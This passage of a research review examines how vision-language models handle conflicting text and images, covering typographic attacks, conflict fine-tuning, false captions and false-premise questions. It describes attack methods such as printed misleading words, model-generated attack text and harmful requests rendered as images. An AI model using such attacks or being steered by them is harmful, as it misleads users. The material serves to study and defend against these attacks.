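The scene does seem to matter, however. When Cheng, Wu and Chang painted everything outside the red outline grey, GPT-5.2's rewriting rate fell from 29.6% to 11.0% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 12.2% to 2.6%. But the grey paint also removed clutter and nearby writing. In a stricter comparison, they placed the same patch of text in two different scenes, one of which suggested the conventional word. The average rewriting rate across 11 models was 11.2% in that scene and 6.9% in the other. GPT-5.2's 11.0% rate with no scene visible indicates that familiarity with the word accounts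 for a good part of the effect.

Both studies tested Gemini 3 Flash. On typed English pages, none of its errors on shuffled words restored the normal spelling, but it rewrote 11.0% of the SceneFaith words. A model that doesn't restore normal spellings in documents may therefore still rewrite words on signs.

The studies' results on word length also appear to conflict. Qwen3-VL-4B rewrote shuffled words of four to six letters most often and never rewrote any of eight letters or more. In SceneFaith, rewriting became more common as words got longer, from 14.3% at four or five letters to 45.0% at ten or more. The difference probably comes from how the researchers altered the words. Shuffling the inside of a long word leaves it barely recognisable, whereas a single doubled or missing letter in a long word is easy to overlook. In both studies, models seem to rewrite most when the print is almost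 a familiar word.

### Could conflict training make rewriting worse?

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether this training damages legitimate reading. Lee, Ak and colleagues tried two prompting methods to reduce rewriting but did not try fine-tuning, and Waseda and colleagues didn't test exact transcription.

Both recipes could damage legitimate reading, because every object question rewards the model for trusting the scene over a printed word that contradicts it. A model that carried this preference over to reading would transcribe "dolphiin" as "dolphin". The text questions in read-or-ignore training may not prevent this, because the right answer is always the word that came with the photograph and the wrong one is unrelated to it. The model could often answer these questions by choosing the word that fits the scene, but that rule gives the wrong answer on SceneFaith. Ignore-text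 training seems riskier, since it never rewards reading.

On the other hand, the text questions require the model to find and report specific printed text despite a competing word. This could just as well make it read more carefully.

A small experiment by Cheng, Wu and Chang shows that fine-tuning can improve literal copying when the training answers are literal copies. They trained Qwen3-VL-4B on 300 pairs of clear and blurred pictures, with the printed string as the target. On the 781 SceneFaith pictures and their blurred copies, the share it copied exactly rose from 67.9% to 81.9%. A further round of reinforcement learning added only half a percentage point. But every marked word in the test is misspelled, so the result can't show whether the trained model now copies all text faithfully or has become biased towards reading words as misspelled. The test needs correctly spelled signs too,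 just as conflict data needs pictures whose added words are true.

Running SceneFaith on Waseda and colleagues' six models before and after training with each recipe would answer the question directly. The evaluation should count rewriting separately from other errors, because a model that has stopped using text might answer "dolphin" by naming the animal it sees. Asking the model to copy misspelled shop names from images where the object shown differs from the word on the sign would distinguish rewriting the text from ignoring it.

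## Does the gain carry over to text unlike the training examples?

All the gains on misleading words described so far were measured on RIO-Bench's own test images, which have the same typeface and stock object questions as the training images. Waseda and colleagues also tested four of their models on Typo-D, a set of 1,570 pictures that Cheng and colleagues built for their prompting experiment. None of these pictures were used in training.

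Typo-D's species questions are about what an ImageNet photograph shows, its complex questions need everyday knowledge, and the rest are about colours and counts. Cheng and colleagues randomly chose which wrong answer to print on each image. Each question has two options, so guessing scores about 50%.

| Typo-D accuracy (%) | Clean, untrained | Clean, after IT-RT | Clean, after RIO-RT | Attacked, untrained | Attacked, after IT-RT | Attacked, after RIO-RT |
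|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.9 | 45.6 | 86.3 | 62.2 | 43.1 | 91.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 86.9 | 78.6 | 85.8 | 48.5 | 61.0 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.8 | 93.4 | 94.5 | 73.9 | 97.9 | 98.0 |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 91.7 | 94.4 | 96.8 | 58.5 | 96.7 | 96.9 |

The gain carried over almost completely for Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Llama-3.2-Vision. Both recipes cut Qwen's error rate on attacked images from about one in four to one in fifty, and both models also improved on clean images.

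Read-or-ignore training helped LLaVA-1.5-7B nearly as much on attacked images, but it lowered the model's accuracy on clean images by 8.6 points, mostly because the model got worse at counting (94.7% to 75.8%) and at complex questions (90.5% to 80.8%).

Ignore-text training made the same model perform worse than it did without training, and halved its accuracy on clean images. Misleading words can't explain that drop, because the clean images have none added. The model scored 28.0% on clean species questions, far below chance, so many of its answers probably matched neither option. It may have learned to reply with a broad Open Images label such as "dog" when the option was a breed. The other three models scored at least 97.5% on these questions after the same training, so the training alone doesn't explain the low score. Reading the model's raw answers would show what went wrong.

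LLaVA-1.5-13B's results were also disappointing. After either kind of training, it scored at least 97% on RIO-Bench's attacked multiple-choice questions but only 61.0% or 62.5% on Typo-D. With the describe-first prompt, which needs no training, it scored 73.3% on Typo-D. The breakdown by question type shows how narrow the gain from training was.

| LLaVA-1.5-13B, attacked Typo-D (%) | Untrained | After IT-RT | After RIO-RT |
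|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 44.1 | 97.0 | 89.6 |
| Complex | 49.9 | 64.2 | 54.9 |
| Counting | 40.0 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
| Colour | 60.0 | 41.0 | 57.4 |

Species questions, which most closely resemble the training question "Which object is present in the image?", account for about four fifths of the gain from read-or-ignore training and all of the gain from ignore-text training. Ignore-text training also lowered accuracy on colour questions by 19 points. This model seems to have learned to resist misleading words mainly when naming objects.

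Waseda and colleagues describe the Typo-D results as clear cross-domain generalisation. That description is fair for read-or-ignore training on three of the four models. However, Typo-D changes the photographs, the questions and the choice of wrong word more than it changes the kind of text, which is still a short computer-printed overlay that gives a false answer.

### Does the model ignore the word or rule it out?

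On RIO-Bench's multiple-choice questions, some trained models did slightly better with a misleading word than without one, a hint that they rule out the printed option. Typo-D shows the same pattern on a larger scale. Five of the eight trained models had a higher average with a false answer on the picture than without it, whereas all four untrained models did much worse with one. These are some of the largest reversals:

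| Typo-D accuracy (%) | Clean | False answer added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, complex questions, untrained | 83.0 | 58.6 |
| after IT-RT | 85.5 | 96.8 |
| after RIO-RT | 88.7 | 97.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, counting questions, untrained | 94.7 | 63.2 |
| after RIO-RT | 75.8 | 87.1 |

When a question has only two options, a model can find the answer by ruling out the printed one. The trained models appear to do this, but that is an inference from their scores. It also assumes that the wrong option in Typo-D is the printed word, which seems likely given how Cheng and colleagues built the set.

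A more innocent explanation is that the models may simply be better practised on images with added words. LLaVA-1.5-7B's counting scores fit this well, because its accuracy on clean images dropped during training and its score with a false number never reached the untrained model's clean score. Qwen's scores on complex questions fit it less well, since its accuracy on clean images rose and its accuracy with a false answer rose much more.

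On RIO-Bench, a hard attack word could also be a useful hint. For example, "fire hydrant" is closely related to "traffic sign", so it might steer a model towards street objects and away from the two less similar options. Such hints can't explain much on Typo-D, where the wrong answers are random.

The models probably learned more than how to rule out options. After read-or-ignore training, LLaVA-1.5-13B still did worse on all four kinds of question with a false answer present than without one. The models also improved on RIO-Bench's open-ended questions, which offer no options to rule out. But ruling out options could still account for a good part of the multiple-choice scores.

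### Printing the right answer

The decisive test is to print the correct option in the same font, at the same sizes and in the same positions. Models without conflict training normally benefit from true words. *Increasing Computation Resolves Conflicts in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a mean accuracy of 85.2% when word and picture agreed, compared with 56.7% when they disagreed.The Typo-D scores allow a rough prediction of how much true words would cost a model that rules out added words. Suppose a model answers a share $c$ of the clean questions correctly. When there is an added word, it rules out that option on a share $r$ of the questions and otherwise answers as before. With two options,

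$$A_{\text{false}} = c + r(1-c), \qquad A_{\text{true}} = c(1-r),$$

where $A_{\text{false}}$ and $A_{\text{true}}$ are its accuracy with a false and a true word. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B's complex questions after ignore-text training, $c$ is 0.855 and $A_{\text{false}}$ is 0.968, so $r$ is about 0.78. Its accuracy with true words would then be only about 19%.

This assumes that the model rules out words as often on easy questions as on hard ones. If it does so only when it would otherwise guess, true words should lower its accuracy by as much as false words raised it, about 11 points, to about 74%. A model that ignores the words would stay at 85.5%. These cases would be easy to distinguish with a 500-question test.

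The test should also include a word that isn't an option and has nothing to do with the question, such as "Tuesday". This would separate ruling out from mere practice with added words. (Deng and colleagues used matching, false and irrelevant text in the same way for descriptions beside an image.)

| Expected accuracy, compared with a clean image | False option added | True option added | Irrelevant word added |
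|---|---|---|---|
| Model ignores the word | Same | Same | Same |
| Model follows the word | Lower | Higher | About the same |
| Model rules the word out | Higher | Much lower | About the same |
| Model is better practised on images with words | Higher | Higher | Higher |

None of this needs any retraining. Waseda and colleagues' software already prints words on images, so it only needs a different list of words.

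The nearest published test uses video. In *When Text Hijacks Vision*, Qi, Cui and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 6,057 samples with three conditions: no added text, text that contradicts the video, and text that agrees with it. They included the third condition partly to catch models that simply negate the text.

Their own system passes each video through two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B's encoder, one of them adapted for reading text. It uses the difference between their features as a signal of conflict. A router inside the language model then sends each token to one of four small trained networks, which specialise in time, actions, objects and positions. The rest of the model stays frozen. On 389 groups of videos that had all three versions, accuracy improved with both false and true text, and the system kept its ability to answer questions about videos with no added text.

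This suggests that a model can learn to resist false text without rejecting true text. But Qi and colleagues included true text in the training data specifically to prevent over-correction, so their model had little reason to learn to reject all text. The result supports adding true text to conflict data. Waseda and colleagues' models were never trained on true overlays, so they may still reject true text. The result also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the data and how much from the extra networks.

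### White letters with a black outline

A model may also be able to take a shortcut on the text questions in read-or-ignore training by skipping anything in the outlined white letters that the false words seem to share.

The scores are compatible with the model having learned to filter out outlined letters, but they don't establish it. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B did slightly worse on text questions when the false word was closer to the answer. After read-or-ignore training, it scored 85.2% with the word far away and 85.5% with it closer. Filtering out outlined letters would stop the word's position from affecting the score, but so would getting better at finding the sign or label that the question asks about.

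Reversing the styles would distinguish the two. The software could give the false word the colour and font of the surrounding print, or erase the true answer and redraw it in white with a black outline. A model that relies on style would then answer with the false word or fail to read the true one. A simpler check is to ask the trained models to read subtitles and meme captions, which are often white with a black outline. If the models have learned the shortcut, they would already be worse at this common and legitimate kind of reading, which none of the published tests cover.

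Lu and colleagues blurred the words, halved their size and redrew them in an italic serif font, among other changes, with little benefit to untrained assistants. The same changes could be used in a broader test of whether a trained model's resistance persists. If the errors return when the text is tilted or set in a new font, the model has learned to recognise a kind of overlay.

### Handwriting, blended text and whole sentences

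Nobody appears to have tested a conflict-trained assistant on handwritten notes. Two results suggest the gain might carry over. PAINT's training on computer-printed words made CLIP much more resistant to real notes, and SCAM's typed and handwritten words fool most assistants without conflict training about equally often. Neither result rules out that a conflict-trained assistant could have learned to disregard only one style of text.

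Lu and colleagues' results for models without conflict training show how much attacks can differ. Besides SCAM's notes, they used SceneTAP, a 2025 collection from Cao and colleagues in which the misleading text matches the scene's perspective and lighting. They also used a set based on *Vision-LLMs Can Fool Themselves with Self-Generated Typographic Attacks* (Qraitem, Tasnim and colleagues, 2024), in which a model generates the misleading text itself.

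| Accuracy under attack, no defence (%) | Handwritten notes | Text blended into the scene | Text generated by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 89.7 | 71.9 | 17.1 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-8B | 92.9 | 72.3 | 11.3 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 78.7 | 59.3 | 4.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 99.1 | 86.8 | 54.8 |

All four models did best on the notes and worst on the generated text. The collections also differ in their questions and in how their misleading words were chosen, so the look of the text is probably not the main reason. The words on SCAM's notes are unrelated to the object, while the generated text was selected by a model to be misleading. A defence that works on sticky notes could therefore leave most of the problem unsolved. Qwen2.5-VL-7B is one of the models that Waseda and colleagues trained, so these scores provide a baseline for testing its trained versions on all three collections.

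Longer text is another gap. RIO-Bench's false answers to text questions are one to three words long, and its other attack words are object names. Qi and colleagues used phrases and full sentences that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote to fit each question. In one video, a baby elephant chases some ducks and falls over, but the caption reads "Jumps in water chasing ducks".

Ordinary fine-tuning did little against these captions. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B with LoRA, its accuracy with contradictory text rose only from 27.8% to 31.0% on videos from the same source as the training data, while their full system reached 77.1%. Sentences may be harder for a model to ignore than single words, but the training was also light. Their settings imply about 220 updates if this run used the same roughly 7,000 samples as the full system, and the learning rate was a tenth of Waseda and colleagues'.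 Training on step-by-step reasoning with the same settings and prompting the model to reason before answering together raised accuracy to 55.9%. So the form of the training answers, or the extra reasoning at test time, seems to matter a lot.

The full system also improved on two other video collections, from 12.1% to 52.7% on TemporalBench and from 28.4% to 42.6% on VideoMME. These figures need some caution, because a chart in the same paper shows the untrained model at 7.1% on VideoMME, not 28.4%. The researchers generated the captions for all three collections in the same way, so the results are evidence of transfer to new videos but provide little evidence of transfer to new kinds of text.

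RIO-Bench uses one image at a time, so it doesn't test whether a word in one picture affects the answer about another. Wang, Zhao and Larson (2025), in *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting*, studied attacks that alter a whole set of images. Repeating the same word across the set would make the attack easier to notice, so they developed ways to vary the words and found that choosing text similar to the image helps the attack. They didn't test whether training on single images protects an assistant that receives several at once. Other scripts and passages longer than a sentence also remain untested.

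### What developers disclose

Developers of commercial and open models may already train them on conflict examples. Their model reports from 2025 and 2026 have not been checked for this, so it would be wrong to assume that current assistants have or haven't had such training.

This affects how to read the results above, because "untrained" only means that Waseda and colleagues hadn't yet fine-tuned the model. If Qwen's developers had already used similar data, the measured gain would be only the improvement left after their training. Test scores are weak evidence of what a model was trained on. GPT-4.1-mini's near-perfect score on sticky notes and 54.8% on generated text could result from training on simple conflicts, or just from being better at recognising objects. A useful disclosure would give the share of training images with misleading words, the share with true ones, and the styles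 of text used.

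## Can training stop an assistant from believing a false description beside the image?

Training can largely stop an assistant from being misled by false descriptions of everyday photographs. After Deng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaVA-NeXT-7B on 1,000 examples, its accuracy on images paired with false descriptions rose from 28.69% to 71.25%. The model also became worse at using true descriptions, so the value of training depends on how often the text an assistant receives is wrong.

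### What 1,000 examples changed

Given an image, a question and its answer, GPT-4o wrote one true description and one false one, each a single sentence sufficient to answer the question without the picture. For a pizza topped with green pepper, the false description named broccoli as the topping. The researchers prompted GPT-4o to give both sentences a similar structure, which makes it harder for a model to recognise the false one by its style. They used random Wikipedia passages as irrelevant text.

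The 1,000 training examples were split evenly between five types: text-only exercises, ordinary image questions, and image questions with true, false or irrelevant text. Training used LoRA and made three passes over the examples. In the tests, a sentence before the added text warned that the text might contain errors, but the untrained models were still misled. The researchers also tried a stronger instruction, asking the untrained models to focus on the image.

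| Everyday photographs (VQAv2), accuracy (%) | No added text | True text | False text | Irrelevant text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B, untrained | 79.45 | 92.32 | 28.69 | 79.43 |
| told to focus on the image | 79.45 | 92.25 | 34.27 | 78.15 |
| after SFT | 77.48 | 87.56 | 71.25 | 77.32 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B, untrained | 85.51 | 92.76 | 50.79 | 83.70 |
| told to focus on the image | 85.51 | 92.62 | 54.78 | 82.82 |
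| after SFT | 84.18 | 87.01 | 82.72 | 84.00 |

When the text was false, the instruction raised scores by 4 to 6 points, while fine-tuning raised them by 43 for LLaVA-NeXT and 32 for Qwen2-VL. After fine-tuning, Qwen2-VL scored only 1.5 points lower with a false description than with no description.

Accuracy with true text fell by 4.8 points for LLaVA-NeXT and 5.8 for Qwen2-VL. These losses are substantial relative to the limited benefit that true text gave before training. A true description originally raised Qwen2-VL's accuracy by 7.3 points over the image alone, but after training it added only 2.8. The model had lost more than half the benefit and was fairly close to ignoring descriptions altogether. LLaVA-NeXT kept 10.1 of its original 12.9 points but remained easier to mislead.

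### How often does the text have to be wrong?

Deng and colleagues summarise each model by averaging its scores with true, false and irrelevant text. This gives false descriptions as much weight as true ones, although most captions and retrieved passages are probably true. Let $f$ be the share of relevant descriptions that are false, $g$ the accuracy gained with false text and $l$ the accuracy lost with true text. Training raises overall accuracy only when

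$$f g > (1-f)\,l, \quad\text{or}\quad f > \frac{l}{g+l}.$$

Applying this to the published scores gives very different thresholds.

| | Gain with false text (points) | Loss with true text (points) | Share of descriptions that must be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photographs, LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 42.6 | 4.8 | 10% |
| Everyday photographs, Qwen2-VL-7B | 31.9 | 5.8 | 15% |
| Documents, LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 32.8 | 15.3 | 32% |
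| Documents, Qwen2-VL-7B | 26.8 | 2.0 | 7% |
| Mathematics, LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 3.8 | 6.1 | 62% |
| Mathematics, Qwen2-VL-7B | 11.4 | 3.8 | 25% |

If one caption in fifty is false, the training lowers overall accuracy in every row. But overall accuracy weights all errors equally. A developer might reasonably accept the loss where someone can plant false text, as on a web page, because an attacker can make the text false when an error would matter most.

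The training mix probably explains part of the loss, because it contains as many false descriptions as true ones. Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly from the image alone. In this mix, the description is true and the model's own answer is wrong on 10% of questions (0.5 × 0.2), while the description is false and the model's own answer is right on 40% (0.5 × 0.8). When the two conflict, the model should therefore keep its own answer. If 95% of descriptions were true, the figures would be 19% and 4%, and the model should follow the description. A mix with more true descriptions would probably preserve more of their value but make the model less resistant to false ones.

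A model could do better than either policy by considering how sure it is of each answer. Deng and colleagues found that untrained models already do this to some extent, following the text more often when they were confident of the text-only answer and unsure of the image-only one. But the false descriptions were specific and worded confidently, so confidence in the text was a poor guide to whether it was true.

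### Documents, mathematics and web pages

All the training images were everyday photographs, but fine-tuning also helped with scanned documents. When the accompanying text was false, it raised LLaVA-NeXT's accuracy on DocVQA from 10.0% to 42.8% and Qwen2-VL's from 57.5% to 84.3%.

LLaVA-NeXT also had its largest loss on the document questions, where its accuracy with true text fell from 90.8% to 75.5%. It could answer only 53.6% of them from the image alone, so accurate text helped it a great deal. Qwen2-VL, which answered 90.5% from the image alone, lost only two points. This training makes models rely less on the accompanying text, which models that are weaker at reading need more.

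False text remained a serious problem on MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images. Fine-tuning raised LLaVA-NeXT's score with false text from 19.7% to 23.5% and Qwen2-VL's from 28.9% to 40.3%. Deng and colleagues attribute the small gains to the difference between mathematics and ordinary image questions. The gains may also be small because the models could not solve many of the problems. LLaVA-NeXT scored 35.8% with no added text, and a model that can't work out the answer has little basis for rejecting a false one.

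The fourth test is to identify the brand a web page belongs to, given a screenshot and the page's text. This matters for detecting phishing pages, which imitate well-known companies. For the false condition, the researchers inserted a made-up brand, "MobrisPremier", before the genuine text. Qwen2-VL was hard to mislead even before training, and its accuracy rose only from 86.5% to 88.8%.

LLaVA-NeXT's average accuracy over the three text conditions reportedly rose from 46.4% to 72.3%. But the three starting scores in the paper average 52.1%, so the gain is closer to 20 points than 26. Most of it came from the irrelevant-text condition, where accuracy rose from 16.3% to 69.1%. When the text gave the made-up brand, accuracy rose from 62.5% to 69.5% (another table gives the starting score as 55.3%). The brand test is therefore better evidence that training helps the model cope with irrelevant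 passages than that it helps the model resist false ones.

GPT-4o wrote the false sentences for the document and mathematics tests using the same prompt as before, so the tests are good evidence of transfer to new images but not to new kinds of false text. Nobody appears to have tested these trained models on the insistent or seemingly expert messages that Zhang, Ding and colleagues used to overturn correct answers.

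### Text-only examples and a theory of the bias

A fifth of the training examples had no image. In an experiment on LLaVA-NeXT, Deng and colleagues removed these examples while keeping the total number the same. They report that a model trained without them may reject text indiscriminately. Exercises that can be answered only from text seem to serve the same purpose as the text questions in read-or-ignore training.

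After training on the full mix, LLaVA-NeXT was better at distinguishing true descriptions from false ones. Its text preference ratio fell from about 86% for both kinds to 60% for true text and 20% for false text. In a separate experiment, more training data lowered the ratio for false text from 58% to 25% and left the ratio for true text fairly steady.

Deng and colleagues also propose a mathematical explanation of why models trust text in the first place. Suppose training uses $N$ text-only examples and $M$ examples with images. With high probability, the expected errors are at most roughly

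$$\text{text-only: } \varepsilon_{\text{txt}} + \frac{M}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} + s, \qquad \text{with images: } \varepsilon_{\text{img}} + \frac{N}{N+M}\,\varepsilon_{\text{cross}} + s.$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{txt}}$ and $\varepsilon_{\text{img}}$ are the lowest errors the model could reach on each kind of data. The term $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ is the largest difference between the text error and the image error that any permitted setting of the weights could produce, and $s$ is a sampling term that shrinks as the data grow. With 900 text-only examples and 100 with images, $\varepsilon_{\text{cross}}$ is multiplied by 0.1 in the limit for text and by 0.9 in the limit for images. The guarantee for image questions is therefore weaker, because language models learn from far more text than images.

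The proof assumes that the examples of each kind are independent draws from a fixed distribution, and that training finds the weights with the lowest average error over all the data together. It also assumes limits on the size of the weight matrices and on how sharply the model's activation and loss functions can change. Most assistants are built differently: a language model is trained on text first and connected to an image encoder later.

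Both limits are upper limits on the error, and a higher limit doesn't imply a higher error. Neither limit covers inputs whose text and image disagree. The theory makes it plausible that data imbalance leaves a model worse at image questions, but it is a conjecture that the imbalance also makes the model trust text over images. Training otherwise identical models on different proportions of text would test this.

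### Questions that assume something false

False text can also be part of the question. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a photograph of a surfing dog with the question "What color is the ball?" The right response is to point out that there is no ball.

The MMMC dataset uses photographs and questions from Visual Genome, a collection with detailed lists of what each picture contains. GPT-4o-mini replaced an object, an attribute or a relationship in each question with one that didn't fit the picture. A language model was then told which detail was false and wrote the target answer from text alone, so it could not misread the picture. After human checks, the dataset had 20,000 questions, 2,000 of them reserved for testing.

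The researchers compared three remedies. The first was a prompt telling the model to check whether the image contains what the question mentions. The second was supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on 10,000 of the examples.

The third was reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Another model, Llama-3.3-70B, compared each answer with the target and gave +1 if the meaning was the same and −1 if it wasn't. SFT pushes the model towards the target's exact words, whereas here any wording with the same meaning earned +1. Reinforcement learning used only 1,000 examples, because longer training made models collapse.

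The table shows how often each model accepted the false premise, as judged by GPT-4o models.

| Answers accepting the false premise (%) | Untrained | Prompt | SFT | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-7B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 70.3 | 57.2 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 83.6 | 84.7 | 52.3 | 29.8 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 67.0 | 50.0 | 42.8 | 31.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 40.6 | 60.0 | 32.8 | 16.8 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 48.0 | 37.4 | 32.0 | 20.5 |
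| GPT-4o | 57.0 | 57.0 | – | – |

Reinforcement learning gave the lowest rate for all five models that received it, and the improvement looks real for four of them. The exception is InstructBLIP, which learned to repeat the same few sentences until it reached the length limit. Its average answer quality fell from 1.85 to 1.48 on a scale from 0 to 4. The prompt was unreliable, helping two models considerably but making the smallest one much worse.

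For Qwen2-VL-7B, the advantage of reinforcement learning over SFT is less certain than it appears in the table. After reinforcement learning, the model's rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 5.1 points, compared with 0.7 after SFT. The GPT-4o judge rated answer quality slightly higher after reinforcement learning than after SFT (2.86 against 2.74), while the Llama judge rated it slightly lower (2.66 against 2.71). A developer who can do only one training run might reasonably choose SFT.

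False relationships, such as a plant said to be growing inside a shed when nothing is growing there, were the hardest to correct. After SFT, Qwen2-VL-7B accepted 25.0% of false objects but 57.4% of false relationships, down from 62.8%. Reinforcement learning reduced these rates to 13.6% and 39.5%. A model can reject a false object just by detecting that it is missing, but rejecting a false relationship requires working out how the objects in the picture are arranged.

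Every question in this version of MMMC has a false premise, so a model that always denied the premise would get a perfect score, even if it also denied that a photograph of a dog showed a dog. The target answers also encourage denial without correction. For a question about a "blue trolley", the target answer is only that the image contains no blue trolley, although the image shows an orange one, which is probably what the user meant.

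Zhang, Zhou and colleagues tested the trained models on nine general benchmarks, including OCRBench, which tests reading. Qwen2-VL-7B's scores changed very little on most of them, and LLaVA-1.5-7B's were also stable. InstructBLIP lost about half its score on MMBench after SFT, and about three quarters on AI2D and MMVet after reinforcement learning. The paper presents these results in a chart without exact scores, so a loss of a few points in reading would be hard to detect. Many general benchmarks also use multiple-choice questions, which give a model little chance to reject the premise.

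Newer datasets include the missing control, questions with true premises. *CAER* (2026) uses an updated MMMC that pairs each false-premise question with an ordinary question about the same image. It measures how often a model wrongly refuses the ordinary question and how often it gets both right. *Judge Before Answer* (2025) also generates both kinds of question. Testing the 2025 models on either dataset would show whether they learned to check the image or just to refuse questions.

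### When the picture is the misleading source

The studies so far treat text as something models trust too much. Lee and colleagues dispute that models have a general bias towards text. They compared typed passages with pictures of the same passages.

They first asked each model a question five times without any evidence and kept it only if all five answers agreed. They then supplied a passage that contradicted this remembered answer, as typed text or as a picture. Let $F_{\text{img}}$ and $F_{\text{txt}}$ be the shares of questions on which the model followed the pictured and the typed passage in all three attempts. The gap between them is

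$$G = 100 \times \frac{F_{\text{img}} - F_{\text{txt}}}{F_{\text{img}} + F_{\text{txt}}}.$$

A positive gap means the model follows pictures more than typed text, and a negative gap means the reverse. With a single passage, 9 of the 13 models had a positive gap on each dataset. Most of the gaps were small, but Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 42.9 on ConflictQA and 22.6 on NQ-SWAP. GPT-4o's gap changed sign between the datasets, from 9.8 to −14.7. Three representative models transcribed the pictured passages almost perfectly, so poor reading doesn't explain the differences.

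The dataset also mattered when a model received two contradictory passages, one typed and one pictured. The gaps were mostly larger on ConflictQA, where a language model wrote separate passages for each answer, than on NQ-SWAP, which changes only the name or phrase that gives the answer. Lee and colleagues suggest that the form of the evidence matters more when the passages differ more.

Order had the strongest effect on some models. On ConflictQA, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a gap of −69.0 when the picture came first and 73.8 when it came second, so it mostly followed whichever came second. The average of the two gaps is a preference for pictures of only 2.4. Half the difference between them, a rough measure of the order effect, is 71.4. LLaVA-1.6-7B had an average of −95.2 and an order effect of only 0.3. Both models appear to have a strong text bias when the picture comes first, but only LLaVA keeps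 it when the order is reversed.

### Four attempts to even out the preference

Lee and colleagues tried to reduce these gaps in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They first prompted it to consider both sources together. They then used 2,620 examples for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Most contained a question and a picture of a false passage, with the original correct answer as the target. The rest were images paired with contradictory claims. For direct preference optimization (DPO), they used 1,834 pairs that favoured the correct answer over the one in the false picture. The last method, steering, does not change the weights. It adds a fixed adjustment to the model's internal activity as it writes, to push it towards typed text.

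| Gap for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on ConflictQA | Picture first, before | Picture first, after | Text first, before | Text first, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | −69.0 | −17.5 | 73.8 | 45.7 |
| SFT | −69.0 | −67.1 | 73.8 | 52.0 |
| DPO | −68.9 | −88.1 | 68.5 | 65.6 |
| Steering, strongest setting | −38.6 | −87.0 | 77.8 | 60.0 |

(The starting scores for steering differ because the researchers tested it on a separate subset.)

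DPO and steering reduced the preference for pictures in one order and increased the preference for typed text in the other. DPO raised the order effect from 68.7 to 76.8. Its training pairs trained the model only to reject pictured answers, so a shift towards typed text is to be expected.

SFT, which Lee and colleagues rate best, was the only training method that moved both gaps towards zero, though it hardly moved the first. The prompt did better than SFT on this model in both orders, but it didn't work on GPT-5.4, whose gap rose from 1.8 to 71.3 with the picture first and from 63.4 to 80.5 with the text first. The prompt almost removed GPT-5.4's order effect but more than doubled its average preference for pictures.

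A gap of zero is also an odd target here. In the two-passage test, both passages are false and the model's remembered answer is correct, so a model could reach zero by following each false passage equally often. How often the model follows pictures is therefore more informative. SFT lowered that rate from 43.8% to 33.5% in the two-passage test. With a single false picture, it fell from 92.9% to 83.3%, so the trained model still usually followed the picture.

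SFT also raised the rate for reliable pictures from 80.36% to 83.93%, which Lee and colleagues take as evidence that the model didn't simply learn to distrust images. It is encouraging that the rate didn't drop sharply, but the rise may mean very little. Both percentages could come from a test with as few as 56 questions, where the rise would be two answers, from 45 to 47.

It is unclear how a model could do much better on the single-passage test. Deng and colleagues' models could check a false description against the photograph, whereas here the model can only compare the passage with its memory, which both true and false passages contradict. An assistant that always preferred its memory would be useless for reading documents with new information.

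### Why there may be no single text bias to remove

A model can follow text more often than images without giving text too much weight. *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (2026) models the choice as a sum,

$$\text{decision} = \text{prior} + \beta_T e_T + \beta_V e_V,$$

where $e_T$ and $e_V$ are the evidence that the model gets from the text and the image, and $\beta_T$ and $\beta_V$ are the weights it gives them. Text in these tests usually provides stronger evidence, because it states the answer outright while the image needs interpreting. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text only 0.56 to 0.68 times as much weight as vision.

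Suppose, with invented numbers, that a false description provides evidence of 3 for the wrong answer and the image provides 1.5 for the right one. With a text weight of 0.6 and a visual weight of 1, the description still outweighs the image, 1.8 to 1.5. Training could correct this by lowering the text weight further, but the model would then make less use of true descriptions, much as Deng and colleagues' models did. Training that helped the model get more from the image would avoid this problem.

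The way software prepares the picture can also change the preference. Lee and colleagues cut Qwen2.5-VL-7B's images into small tiles, as LLaVA does, without changing the model's weights. Its single-passage gap on NQ-SWAP went from 9.7 to −37.2, close to LLaVA's −34.9. The smaller tiles may have made the passage harder to read. A transcription test with the new tiles would show whether this happened.

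Preferring images to text can also do harm. Lee and colleagues found that three open models complied with harmful requests more often when the requests were turned into images, by an average of 7.0 percentage points. Training a model to trust images more could make this worse if the model doesn't distinguish a photographed scene from instructions written in a picture.

Studies disagree about the direction of the order effect. Deng and colleagues found that Phi-3.5 relied on text more when the text came before the image. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Judgments*, found the reverse in the models they tested, whose answers consistently shifted towards the image when it came after conflicting text. They swapped only the text and image and kept the instructions in place, and they point out that earlier studies often moved the instructions too. That may explain the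 disagreement, although the models also differed.

Deng and colleagues don't report their fine-tuned models' scores separately for each order of description and image, so the rise from 28.69% to 71.25% could be larger or smaller in an application that puts the description on the other side of the image. Repeating the test with the order swapped would need no further training.

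## Do preference pairs that favour grounded answers help?

Training on preference pairs makes vision-language assistants invent fewer objects, sometimes far fewer. Nobody appears to have tested preference-trained assistants on typographic attacks, so it is unknown whether the training also makes them resist misleading printed words. The effect on reading ranges from a loss of 11 points on TextVQA with one method to a gain of nearly 8 on a chart benchmark with another.

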